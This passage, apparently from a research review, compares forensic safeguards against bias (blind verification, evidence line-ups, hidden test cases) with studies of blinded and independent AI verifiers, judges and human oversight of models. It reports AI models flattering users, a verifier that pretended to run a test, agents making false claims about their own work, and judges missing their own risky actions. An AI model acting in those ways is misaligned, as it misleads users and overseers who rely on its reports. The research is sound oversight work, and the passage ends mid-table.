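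### Case managers and evidence line-ups

Somebody has to read the whole file to decide what the examiner should see. Krane and colleagues propose giving this job to a *case manager*, who also talks to the police, chooses which items to test and how, and may supervise the work until there is a DNA profile to interpret. The analyst who interprets the profile never learns about any confession or eyewitness. The manager can still leak information by accident, and knowing the detective's theory can still bias the manager's choice of items to test.

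Many examiners work in laboratories without a case manager. *Reducing the impact of cognitive bias in decision making* (Kunkler and Roy, 2023) suggests that these examiners begin calls with investigators by asking not to hear about confessions, criminal records or other people's opinions of the evidence. If they learn such things anyway, they should write down what they learned and when.

A case manager can't hide the suspect's fingerprint from the examiner who compares it, but receiving only that print suggests to the examiner that the police expect a match. An *evidence line-up* weakens that suggestion by mixing the suspect's sample with fillers, which are similar samples from people known to be innocent.

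Suppose the suspect is innocent but the examiner, expecting a match, wrongly declares one. If the examiner has only the suspect's print to compare, the error always implicates the suspect. If the examiner also has five fillers and all six prints look equally plausible, the error implicates the suspect one time in six. The other five times, the examiner picks a filler, and the laboratory knows at once that this is a mistake.

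The arithmetic depends on fillers that closely resemble the latent print. Mayfield's print had come from a computer search for close matches, so it would still have stood out among fillers chosen at random, which would have looked much less like the latent print.

Examiners also need to know that the line-up may contain no match. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which examiners decided whether any of four bullets came from a particular gun, and none did. On the three difficult bullets, 19% of the answers were false matches, and an inquiry found that some participants had assumed "an identification had to be present".

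### Blind verification

In blind verification, the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reported in 2011 that the FBI had made it mandatory for some fingerprint cases and had rewritten its procedures so that examiners documented every phase of their work. According to excerpts from the same report in Forensic Resources' *Review of the FBI's Progress Responding to the Recommendations*, examiners now had to study the latent print ridge by ridge and document the analysis separately from the comparison. The cases for blind verification included those with a single identification, as in the Mayfield case. Blind verification is sensible in these cases because no second print from the same person is available to support or contradict the first.

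Scurich and Albright want laboratories to stop using non-blind verification. They call it "worse than ineffective" because a court may believe that two people reached the same conclusion independently. One examiner who reported a false match in the 2023 test had asked a colleague to verify the result, and the colleague, who knew the examiner's answer, agreed with it.

### One fingerprint from arrival to report

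The following invented case uses all these procedures. Someone left a smudged print on a windowsill during a burglary, and a neighbour with a criminal record has confessed.

| Step | What the examiner knows | What goes into the record |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Nothing yet. Only the case manager has read the file. | What the manager will send and what will stay hidden, including the confession |
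| Analysis | The latent print, the surface it came from and how the police lifted it | 14 minutiae (nine certain, four uncertain, one doubtful), a smear at the left edge, and a decision that the print is usable |
| Line-up | Also six exemplars, labelled A to F, of which one or none may match | When the examiner first saw them |
| Comparison | The same | 13 minutiae agree with D as first recorded. An uncertain ridge ending now looks like a split. The examiner adds a point near the smear. |
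| Evaluation | The same | D matches, on 13 unchanged points, one revised and one added |
| Blind verification | A second examiner has the latent print and the exemplars in a new order, but no notes or conclusion | A second set of minutiae and a second conclusion |
| Unmasking | Both examiners' results, and which exemplar is the neighbour's | Whether the examiners agreed, and whether they chose the neighbour or a filler |

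The chart of a match would show 15 corresponding points, the same number that Green charted for Mayfield. But here anyone could see that the examiner had recorded 13 of them before seeing an exemplar.

Suppose that one of the nine certain points, a ridge ending, corresponds to a split in D. The examiner can't simply change the marking. The case manager sends the latent print by itself to another examiner and asks what is at that spot. If the second examiner also finds an ending, the difference stands and rules D out unless there is good evidence of distortion.

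A laboratory also needs a rule for when the first examiner and the verifier disagree. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, the two discuss their reasons, and a third examiner works on the case if they can't agree. The discussion is no longer blind, so a senior colleague's opinion could still prevail. Keeping both original records at least lets a court see that the two disagreed.

### Test cases in ordinary work

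Accredited laboratories have to test their examiners, who usually know they are being tested. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report that in a 1977 study of US laboratories, false positives and false negatives were both more common on samples that looked like routine work than on declared tests. The tests may also be too easy. Scurich and Albright report that the president of a leading test provider acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier.

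Hundl and colleagues describe how the Houston laboratory hides test cases among real ones. Its quality staff make up a suspect with an online name generator, pick a street address from a map, and package the evidence as the police would. Police officers let the staff submit requests in their names. The staff tell the officer named on each request about the test, because an officer who didn't recognise the case when an examiner called could give it away.

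Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the staff submitted 973 test cases. Examiners completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests. They recognised some by the neat handwriting, and one because a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would hold it. An examiner who spots a test and explains how gets a Starbucks gift card, and one who guesses wrong pays a dollar. The staff use the explanations to make later tests harder to spot.

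The laboratory judged all 901 results satisfactory, but that total overstates the evidence on pattern comparison. About three-quarters were toxicology or drug tests, which depend much less on judging whether two patterns look alike. Only 25 were ordinary firearms tests, and 25 cases without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11%. The laboratory also counted some fingerprint cases as satisfactory even though the computer search had left the donor off its list of candidates, giving the examiner no chance to find the right person.

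The tests were still useful for finding faults that a declared test would miss. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for a fingerprint examination, and testing the drugs first made that examination impossible. The laboratory then assigned another person to check whether the box was ticked.

### Whether the procedures reduce errors

Houston has shown that a large laboratory can run blind tests and blind verification for years. Costa Rica's forensic service piloted training, linear sequential unmasking and blind tests in its handwriting and documents unit. OSAC, a US body that develops forensic standards, says that the cognitive scientist Adele Quigley-McBride helped to design the pilot. The Justice Department's *Costa Rica* (2025), a report by the American programme that supported the pilot, describes the work as a foundation for full-scale use and says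 that very few laboratories have successfully introduced significant measures against bias. The report gives no error rates, so it is evidence that a laboratory can adopt these procedures, but not that they make verdicts more accurate.

There is little evidence on how any of the remedies affects accuracy. Scurich and Albright found only one study of verification in firearms work. In that study, the odds that the verifier disagreed with the first examiner were five times higher when the verifier was blind, and the effect was greater when the first examiner had the higher professional status. This is good evidence that verifiers who know the first examiner's conclusion sometimes accept one they would not have reached themselves. But the study used real cases with unknown answers, so it can't show whether blind verification improved accuracy. A blind verifier will disagree more often both when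 the first examiner is wrong and when the verifier is wrong. Houston's 40 blind verifications have the same limitation. The two examiners initially disagreed in eight of them and later reached agreement, but that doesn't establish who had been right.

In an experiment with known answers, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) asked fingerprint specialists to verify conclusions, some of which supposedly came from a famous examiner. Specialists given this context gave fewer definite answers, and fewer wrong ones, than a control group. Knowing the first conclusion seems to have made the specialists cautious, which is a bias but not the one that blind verification mainly aims to prevent.

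Kunkler and Roy cite two reviews as showing that fillers reduce bias in line-ups. In the classic experiment, published in 1987, Larry Miller found far fewer false matches between hairs when the suspect's sample came with fillers. In a commentary on sequential unmasking, Brent Ostrum noted that Miller's examiners were 14 students on advanced crime laboratory courses, and doubted that results from such students apply to qualified examiners.

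Sequential unmasking has the strongest theoretical support but perhaps the weakest direct evidence. Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, agreed with Krane and colleagues about the danger of bias but objected that nobody knew how often it affected DNA results, so laboratories that adopted the procedure wouldn't know whether it had helped. Krane and colleagues replied that people tend to see what they expect, and that it would be foolish to assume DNA analysts are immune. That is a fair reason to adopt a precaution that takes little effort, but it doesn't answer Wells's point about measuring the benefit. Related fields have a similar gap. DiCiro and Sreenivasan cite a systematic review of forensic mental health assessments in which most studies measured bias but few described an effective remedy.

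Houston's hidden test cases could fill this gap because their correct answers are known. A laboratory could randomly assign them to the old or the new procedure. But if a remedy halved an error rate of 2%, a study would need about 4,600 cases to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At Houston's 2018 target of ten fingerprint comparisons a month, that would take nearly 40 years. Many laboratories would have to pool their results, or use harder cases in which errors are more common.

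### What counts as relevant

Each of these procedures assumes that somebody can say what an examiner needs to know, which is easy in some cases. Kunkler and Roy count a suspect's race, religion and confession as irrelevant to analysing physical evidence. But an examiner comparing fibres needs to know if the clothing lay in the desert for months, because the sun may have faded it.

Sometimes the evidence contains the biasing information. An examiner looking at the handwriting in a threatening letter can hardly avoid reading the threat. In other cases, cropping helps. An examiner comparing graffiti symbols doesn't need the part of the photograph that shows the suspect holding the spray can.

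A true confession makes it more likely that the fingerprint belongs to the suspect, so an examiner who takes it into account could be right more often. The best reason to shield the examiner anyway is that the court will also hear about the confession and may count it twice. Suppose the confession should multiply the odds of guilt by 10 and the fingerprint should multiply them by 100, for a combined factor of 1,000. If the examiner lets the confession strengthen the reading and reports the fingerprint alone as worth 1,000, a court that then takes the confession into account will multiply the odds by 10,000. Krane and colleagues also warn that bias can make the statistics in a DNA report misleading.

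This reply depends on the examiner reporting on one item while somebody else combines the evidence. A pathologist who has to classify a death as an accident or a homicide does part of the combining, which is why the dispute over the caregiver in the pathology experiment was so hard to settle. The pathologist could still record the injuries before learning about the circumstances.

### Costs and missing context

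A practical objection to hidden testing is the time and staff it requires. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like Houston's needs at least two full-time employees. In 2018 the laboratory spent about $28,900 on samples for hidden toxicology tests, compared with less than $1,800 for the declared ones it bought, but supplies for the hidden fingerprint tests cost $20.

*A risk-based approach to cognitive bias in forensic science* argues for restraint in adopting safeguards against bias. Forensic Science SA, a laboratory in South Australia, assessed the risk from bias across its disciplines and the safeguards it already had. The paper supports simple, cheap measures but concludes that going further would bring limited benefit. Assessing risk is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it relies on estimates of how often bias causes errors, and the same lack of data weakens both those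 estimates and the case for the remedies. The remedies also differ greatly in the effort they require. Recording the latent print before looking at the exemplar takes a few minutes, and a laboratory can reserve blind verification for difficult prints or for cases that depend on a single match.

Others worry that an examiner who knows less will do worse work. Krane and colleagues accept that some context is necessary. The material on which a stain was found may determine how to extract the DNA, for example, but the case manager can make that decision. Sequential unmasking also only delays relevant information, so the examiner can still correct an early mistake.

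That approach works less well outside the laboratory. An examiner can record a first impression of a fingerprint and then look at it again, but a crime scene may be gone by then, and an investigator who doesn't know what witnesses reported may fail to collect something important. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of research on crime scene examination, found no current guidelines on what investigators should be told before they arrive. According to the review, it is unclear how LSU-E would work there. The review recommends that whoever briefs the investigators use neutral language, and that the investigators record everything they were told.

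## Trials of blinding and independent checking in AI verifiers

The developer of an AI verifier can tell the model to ignore something it has read, or put the same question to a fresh copy that never read it. In January 2026 Christian and Mazor compared these options on two older models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### Telling a model to ignore a fact

Christian and Mazor wrote 65 scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had eight versions, covering two genders and four racial groups, and a ninth that mentioned neither and used "they". They measured the logarithm of the model's odds of answering "yes" to each version, then compared it with the result for the neutral one. A gap of 1.34 on this scale changes the odds of a "yes" by a factor of about 3.8, and a gap of 3.85 by a factor of about 47.

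| What the model received | Average gap from the blind answer, Qwen2.5-7B | Average gap, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted version later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |
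| The answer of a copy that saw only the redacted version | below 1.34 | below 3.85 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from those they gave when they really didn't know. The instructions weakened the average preference for some groups, but they also shifted individual answers, often towards "yes". In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 slightly favoured men by default but clearly disfavoured them when told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender.

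The researchers did the redacting themselves for the last row. The models were unreliable when they had to do it. When told to ignore race and gender and given a tool for querying a copy, Qwen used the tool in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. Pronouns revealed the person's gender in 78% of Qwen's queries and 33% of GPT-4.1's. A developer should therefore remove the cue before the model sees the case.

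A second experiment tested flattery using 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about when to wash up. Each prompt included both sides' accounts, and only the labels "my side" and "their side" were swapped. Both models strongly favoured the user. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other party. The blinded copy saw the labels "Person D" and "Person Q". Its answer greatly reduced the informed model's bias, but some bias remained because the informed model sometimes overruled the copy.

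Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly" sycophantic, but the figures support a weaker claim. GPT-4.1 overruled its blinded copy in 24% of cases where the copy had sided against the user, but also in 17% of cases where the copy had sided with the user. Flattery can't explain the 17%, so it probably accounts for only the difference of seven percentage points. The figures for Qwen show the same pattern but are inconsistent. An override leaves two conflicting answers on record for a reviewer to inspect. If the hidden fact is irrelevant, though, it is simpler to use the blinded copy's verdict and never ask the informed model.

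The experiments show that blinding removes the influence of a cue. They don't show whether it makes verdicts more accurate, because these decisions had no correct answers, or whether it reduces invented evidence, because the models answered in a single word.

Blinding can also remove evidence that a judge needs. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, judges that checked answers without the source document reached a balanced accuracy of at most 0.587, where guessing scores 0.5. Judges that had the document reached at least 0.775. The developer therefore has to hide the reviewer's opinion but keep the evidence available.

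### Answering questions without seeing the draft

A verifier's own first answer can bias it too. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, proposed a way for a model to check a draft without rereading it:

1. The model drafts an answer. Asked for politicians born in New York City, it includes Hillary Clinton.
2. It writes questions that would test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
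3. It answers the questions, ideally in a new prompt that doesn't contain the draft. It says Chicago.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a corrected version without Clinton.

They tested the method on Llama 65B, a very old model, with 56 questions of this kind.

| Method | Correct names per answer | Wrong names per answer | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
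| Questions answered with the draft in view | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Draft hidden, questions answered together | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| Draft hidden, each question answered separately | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

Most of the improvement came from checking the draft at all rather than from hiding it during the checks, which also removed about a third of the correct names. Hiding the draft mattered more on a harder set of lists, where the share of correct names rose from 12% to 15% with the draft in view and to 21% or 22% with it hidden.

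The method doesn't always work on newer models. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) describes a trial with four models and no outside tools. For questions about formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, the error rate was 29.5% with the method and 31.3% without it, which the researchers count as no improvement. A fresh prompt stops the model from copying its draft, but the second answer still comes from the same memory, so asking again won't help if the model never learned the formation energy.

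In *MARCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the blind checker documents to read. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small and dated model, to play three roles. The model answers a question from documents, splits that answer into smaller questions, and answers those from the documents without seeing the original answer. The training penalizes the whole attempt for a single mismatch. They report a substantial drop in unsupported statements. However, one model plays all three roles, so if it misreads a document the same way twice, that counts as agreement. An original answer that states fewer figures is also less likely to produce a mismatch.

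The closest counterpart to studying a latent print before the exemplar comes from medicine, where an AI judge compares an AI scribe's note of a consultation with the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge designs on pairs of notes that differed in one fact. The judges scored the flawed note below the intact one in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%.

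Fox and colleagues then had a model list the facts in the transcript before it saw the note, and then look for each one in the note. This flagged 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and raised false alarms on 2.7% of intact ones. A single prompt that did both steps with everything in view caught more omissions (36.9%) but raised more false alarms (6.2%). The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blinding.

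They also tried the procedure on notes from commercial scribes in which a panel had confirmed an omission. In three-quarters of the notes it flagged, it identified the same missing fact as the panel. The other flags could include real omissions that the panel had overlooked, so at most a quarter of the flags had only invented reasons.

### Auditors that trust a tool

A verifier may also receive claims from software that is sometimes wrong. Static analysis tools inspect a program without running it and report, for example, whether the code checks a number before using it. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave such reports to language models that were looking for security flaws in C and C++ functions. They used pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, and falsified some of the reports to indicate either that a missing check was present (a *false assurance*) or that an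 existing check was missing (a *false alarm*).

For comparison, each false report had a matching true report about the same operations. False assurances cut the share of vulnerable functions that DeepSeek-chat caught from 75% to 64%. False alarms, though intended to lower the share of repaired functions it correctly cleared, raised it from 67% to 79%. The alarm pointed the model to the relevant line, where it found the check. DeepSeek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances.

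A model that calls nearly everything vulnerable leaves a false alarm little room to change its verdict. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false report moved verdicts towards its own claim:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true report)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true report)

They fixed their hypothesis in advance and tested seven more models: GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and three versions of Qwen3.7. None of these was among the best models of December 2026. The average assurance shift was +0.11 and the average alarm shift was −0.06. Across all eleven model configurations tested, no false alarm significantly lowered accuracy.

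This seems to conflict with the earlier section's finding that false expert notes usually did more damage when they claimed failure. The difference may be how specific the claims were. A model can refute a false claim like "Line 12 lacks a check" by reading line 12, but "An expert found this work inadequate" doesn't identify a particular flaw it could look for.

When asked in a separate call only to compare claims with the code, DeepSeek-chat rejected 76% of the false assurances but just 2% of the true ones. It was much less reliable on warnings, rejecting 79% of the false ones but also 45% of the true ones.

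Liu and Gao tried several remedies. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on the functions used to choose the remedy. On new functions, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. They also had the model reach a verdict before it saw the report and then reconsider, but this did little against false assurances. The remedy they chose checked every claim in a separate call, then showed the auditor which claims the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of functions, with the hypothesis again fixed beforehand, DeepSeek-chat's accuracy under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the reports were true. Qwen-plus improved from 78% to 84%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

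During development, showing the auditor the rejected claims worked better than silently deleting them. This comparison was exploratory, but it is a reason to keep a record of refuted evidence.

### Fresh sessions and separate judges

The easiest independent check is to have the model judge the work in a new conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models more often failed to report their own risky or incorrect actions when judging them in the same conversation that produced them than in a new one. Telling a model in a new conversation that the action was its own did not by itself increase these failures.

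Reviewing in a new session may help only a little when the task is to find errors in a document. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Claude's F1 score was 28.6% when it reviewed them in a new session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%. An earlier version of Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported a clear advantage for the new session, but that result came from the first of three runs.

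Adding a different model helped more. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) provides separate evidence for choosing a different model as the verifier, reporting that models too readily accept wrong solutions from themselves and from their own model family.

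*TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of blind verification to score proofs of 398 research-level theorems in computer science. A preliminary step compares any results the proof cites with the original papers. Three separate runs of GPT-5.5 then receive only the problem and the proof, without the discussion that led to it, in which another verifier may already have approved it. At least two of the three runs must pass the proof.

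The voting rule helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If each of the three judges wrongly passes 20% of flawed proofs and their errors are independent, two or more will pass a flawed proof about 10% of the time. If all three miss the same errors, the rate stays at 20%. The rate for three runs of one model is probably somewhere in between.

Yang and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 score the same proofs. The number of accepted problems hardly changed for most systems, but it fell by 12 for two of the four systems built on GPT-5.5, from 84 to 72 and from 96 to 84. Even where the totals were similar, the judges may have disagreed about individual proofs. One of the researchers checked ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 26%. They report no such check of rejected proofs, where invented flaws would cause errors.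 Both judges are now at least one generation behind the newest models.

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) uses a stricter rule, accepting a proof only if it passes five checks in a row. The verifier lists critical errors and gaps in a proof, an optional step deletes mistaken complaints, and the model then revises the proof. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, all now dated, the system solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems.

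If the five checks were independent, a flawed proof with a 20% chance of passing each one would pass all five only once in 3,125 attempts. But a sound proof with a 10% chance of failing each check would fail at least one 41% of the time, so the step that deletes mistaken complaints is important. Huang and Yang describe their verifier as quite reliable and note that it sometimes demands a justification for nearly trivial steps, but they give no error rates for it or for the deletion step.

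Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) found in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* that each extra run of a verifier caught more real errors but also added more false ones. They reduced the number of false errors by rewriting a proof as self-contained blocks and checking each block with only the assumptions it needs. With GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs on competition proofs, this method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof than checking the whole text, and caught about as many real errors.

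A smaller test used GPT-5.5 on 16 research-level proofs and counted an error as found only if the model also gave the right reason for it. A single run of the block method found 66% of the errors that expert referees had identified, compared with 54% for the whole-proof method. About 23% of the errors it reported matched nothing in the referees' reports, compared with 24% for the whole-proof method. Some of these may be real errors that the referees missed, but the similar rates provide no evidence that smaller blocks stop a strong model from inventing flaws.

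False acceptances matter most when later work builds on them. *Danus* (2026) describes a mathematical system whose verifier sees only a submitted proof and the facts it cites. One of the system's theorems rests on 664 supporting facts, so an error rate of 1% would make about seven of them false. Its developers say that the verifier almost never accepted a flawed proof and that they had to withdraw an accepted fact only once.

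### Mechanical checks on the evidence

Ordinary software can do some of this checking. Suppose a verifier must use a council's notice and a photograph to decide whether the council closed a bridge on Monday.

| What the verifier cites | Result of a mechanical check | What the check achieves |
|---|---|---|
| A quotation, "the bridge will close on Monday", that is not in the notice | No match | Catches the invention |
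| A link to a second notice that doesn't exist | The page won't open | Catches the invention |
| A real line from the notice, "engineers inspect the bridge every Monday" | Match | Misses that the line doesn't show a closure |
| Two shadows in the photograph that disagree, though it has no shadows | No text to compare | Can't test the claim |

Exact matching needs precise rules. The instructions for *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a test of legal references, count a quotation as invented if any visible part of it doesn't appear word for word in the court's opinion. An ellipsis can replace omitted words, but the remaining words must still match exactly.

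Models often support their claims with real quotations that prove too little. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models answer 222 clinical questions from medical guidelines and attach quotations to their claims. Claude Opus 5 attached at least one accurate quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but according to another model, the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 98.3% and 75.6%, and newer models have since replaced both. Most of Claude's other claims had partial support, and better quotations from the same guidelines raised the fully supported share to 85.1%. The claims were therefore mostly sound, but the model had quoted too little.

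Searching for a single word or number is a weaker test than matching a quotation. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) examined values AI agents entered when using tools. Between 51% and 57% of the invented values appeared somewhere in the conversation, so a search for the value would not have flagged them.

Looking up citations also helps. In *CiteCheck* (2026), models sorted scientific references into correct, slightly wrong and seriously wrong. Web search raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 70.1% to 81.6% and GPT-5.4's from 64.8% to 73.7%. But failing to find a source doesn't prove that somebody invented it. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that 8 of 75 references that an automatic lookup had classified as invented were real.

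Rerunning commands would catch a verifier that only pretended to run a test or a search, as Copilot did in the photograph audit. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a separate agent repeats every check from a clean start before anyone uses the work. However, a rerun can miss a fault in the checking program itself. When the project's developers deliberately damaged their own proof checker, one version printed "verified" for every proof it rejected, and it would have done so on every rerun.

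Sanayei and colleagues combine mechanical checks with blind reading in Sauron, the most accurate judge in their comparison of agentic judges. Each claim must cite the location of its source. Software compares exact values, such as a savings goal of $20,000, with the stored record. If a claim needs interpretation, a separate model sees only the claim and the cited passage. If Sauron can't retrieve the source cited for a claim that an agent emailed a report, it rejects the claim.

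In a test with 637 pairs of faulty and clean runs, Sauron caught 97% of the planted faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. The faults included false claims by agents about their own work but no false claims by the judge, so the test doesn't measure how often Sauron catches its own fabrications.

### Ranking the remedies

This ranking puts the remedies with the strongest evidence first.

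| Remedy | Main evidence | Outcome tested |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cue from the judge | A verdict can't depend on a cue that the judge never receives. Christian and Mazor confirm that instructions are no substitute. | Changed verdicts only |
| Check each claim separately against its source | Liu and Gao's test on new data, though only one of two models clearly improved, and Sanayei and colleagues' planted faults | Verdicts, and false claims planted by researchers |
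| List the facts before reading the work | Fox and colleagues' clinical notes | Verdicts, and whether the judge named the right omission |
| Answer checking questions without the draft | Dhuliawala and colleagues' success with an old model, and a failure in chemistry | Invented facts in answers, not in reasons for a verdict |
| Use several judges or runs | Barkallah and colleagues' measurements. Yang and colleagues and Huang and Yang give little or no data on verifier errors. | Mostly verdicts, with one small test of reasons |
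| Tell the judge to ignore the cue | Large benefits in some experiments, and none or harm in others | Changed verdicts only |

Proof-Before-Preference, the evidence lock from the third section, should rank near the bottom because ties explain much of its apparent benefit. Meta-verification targets invented flaws, but its best result relies on grades from the model that also supplied the training reward.

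None of these studies measured whether a judge invents less evidence when it never sees the cue, which leaves a large gap in the evidence for blinding, the top remedy. The experiment with false expert notes already produced much of the data needed, but its researchers checked for fabrication only in runs where the verdict had changed. Counting the invented claims in all runs, with and without the note, would show how much blinding reduces them.

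## Whether a second reader catches invented evidence

A verifier can invent evidence even when it receives no cue. The harm depends on whether the next reader, who may be a person or another model, catches the invented evidence. If that reader believes it, the same mistake gets a second approval.

### People checking a model that knows more than they do

AI researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone.

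In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts and found that, on general-knowledge questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they reached the right answer and 5.6 when they reached a wrong one. They did best when they sent none. If questioning the model exposed its mistakes, one might expect longer conversations to help. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

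The transcripts don't prove this, because hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But the simple strategy could produce the 2022 result. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options for the rest, which gives a score of 55%. The model gets 70% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person uses the model's answers only for the questions they don't know, they score 82% (40% plus 70% of the remaining 60%) without examining its reasoning. Once the model correctly answers every question the person knows, the two together do no better than the model alone.

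In a first experiment with 192 people, GPT-3.5 Turbo alone got 75% of two-option questions right, while people who could consult it got 69%. People who also read the model's arguments for both options got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

The main experiment gave people more time and let them use the web. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They gave a first estimate, read an answer with reasons from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. They knew the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received a list of questions, written by the same model, to guide their research.

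The group with the list got 73% right and the group without it got 74%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so a participant who accepted all of them without doing any research would have done about as well.

Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them. They gained less confidence in wrong answers than in right ones, so the research had some value. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the model. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

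Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but only if research would probably have turned one up if the answer were wrong. Suppose a reader is 75% confident in each of 100 answers, 75 of which are right, and research exposes 10 of the 25 wrong ones. The reader's confidence in the other 90 should rise to 83%, but average confidence in the 25 wrong answers should fall to 50%, because the reader now rejects ten of them. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that participants treated an unsuccessful search as stronger evidence than it was. GPT-4 got only 12 of the questions wrong, so a few unusually misleading ones could have strongly affected that average.

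Recchia and colleagues counted wrong answers, not invented details. An invented detail is especially likely to go undetected in this kind of search, because nobody publishes a page saying, for example, that there was no fire on Corkidi Street, the address ChatGPT supplied for the Glasgow video.

They conclude that an oversight method should work better than simply accepting the model's answer, and should still work when the human judge already knows or expects that answer. Their participants recorded an opinion before seeing GPT-4's answer, but they had not yet done any research. A test modelled on forensic blind verification would have participants do the 20 minutes of research before seeing the model's answer.

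### Whether the reasons help readers find errors

A good rationale should make a right answer easier to accept and a wrong one easier to reject. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this *error verifiability*. To measure it, they first ask a rater to judge an answer without its justification, which sorts the answers into four groups:

- **FP:** wrong answers that the rater accepted.
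- **TN:** wrong answers that the rater rejected.
- **FN:** right answers that the rater rejected.
- **TP:** right answers that the rater accepted.

A rater then judges the same answers with the justification. The score is the average share of correct judgments across the four groups:

v = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

A rater who accepts everything is right about every answer in FN and TP and wrong about every answer in FP and TN, and so scores 0.5. Without this balancing, the same rater would score 0.9 on a model that is right 90% of the time.

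Most of the raters were models: GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, all now dated. Zhu and colleagues compared them with 19 students on 40 competition mathematics problems and found moderate agreement (a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues did not compare the models with people on factual questions, so those results depend on the model raters alone.

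Training that made models more accurate did not make their errors easier to find. Tulu 3.1 8B's accuracy on school arithmetic rose by 56 percentage points between its first and last training stages, while its verifiability hardly changed. During one of those stages, which trains the model to write the kind of answer people prefer, raters' success in the FP group fell from 71.7% to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent writing had removed the signs of a mistake.

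They also compared seven models, all of which now have newer successors: Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4. The most accurate models tended to have the lowest verifiability, mainly because raters missed more of their wrong answers. This doesn't necessarily mean that stronger models write more misleading justifications, since their remaining mistakes tend to be on harder questions. Each test also had only 200 questions, so strong models gave few wrong answers to measure.

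Two remedies improved the scores of the three small models. For mathematics, Tulu compared each answer with several alternatives and rewrote the justification to point out where they disagreed. For factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each claim, and the rewritten justification marked the doubtful ones. The table shows verifiability before and after the remedy.

| Task | Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
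|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Compare answers | 0.76 → 0.80 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.73 → 0.80 |
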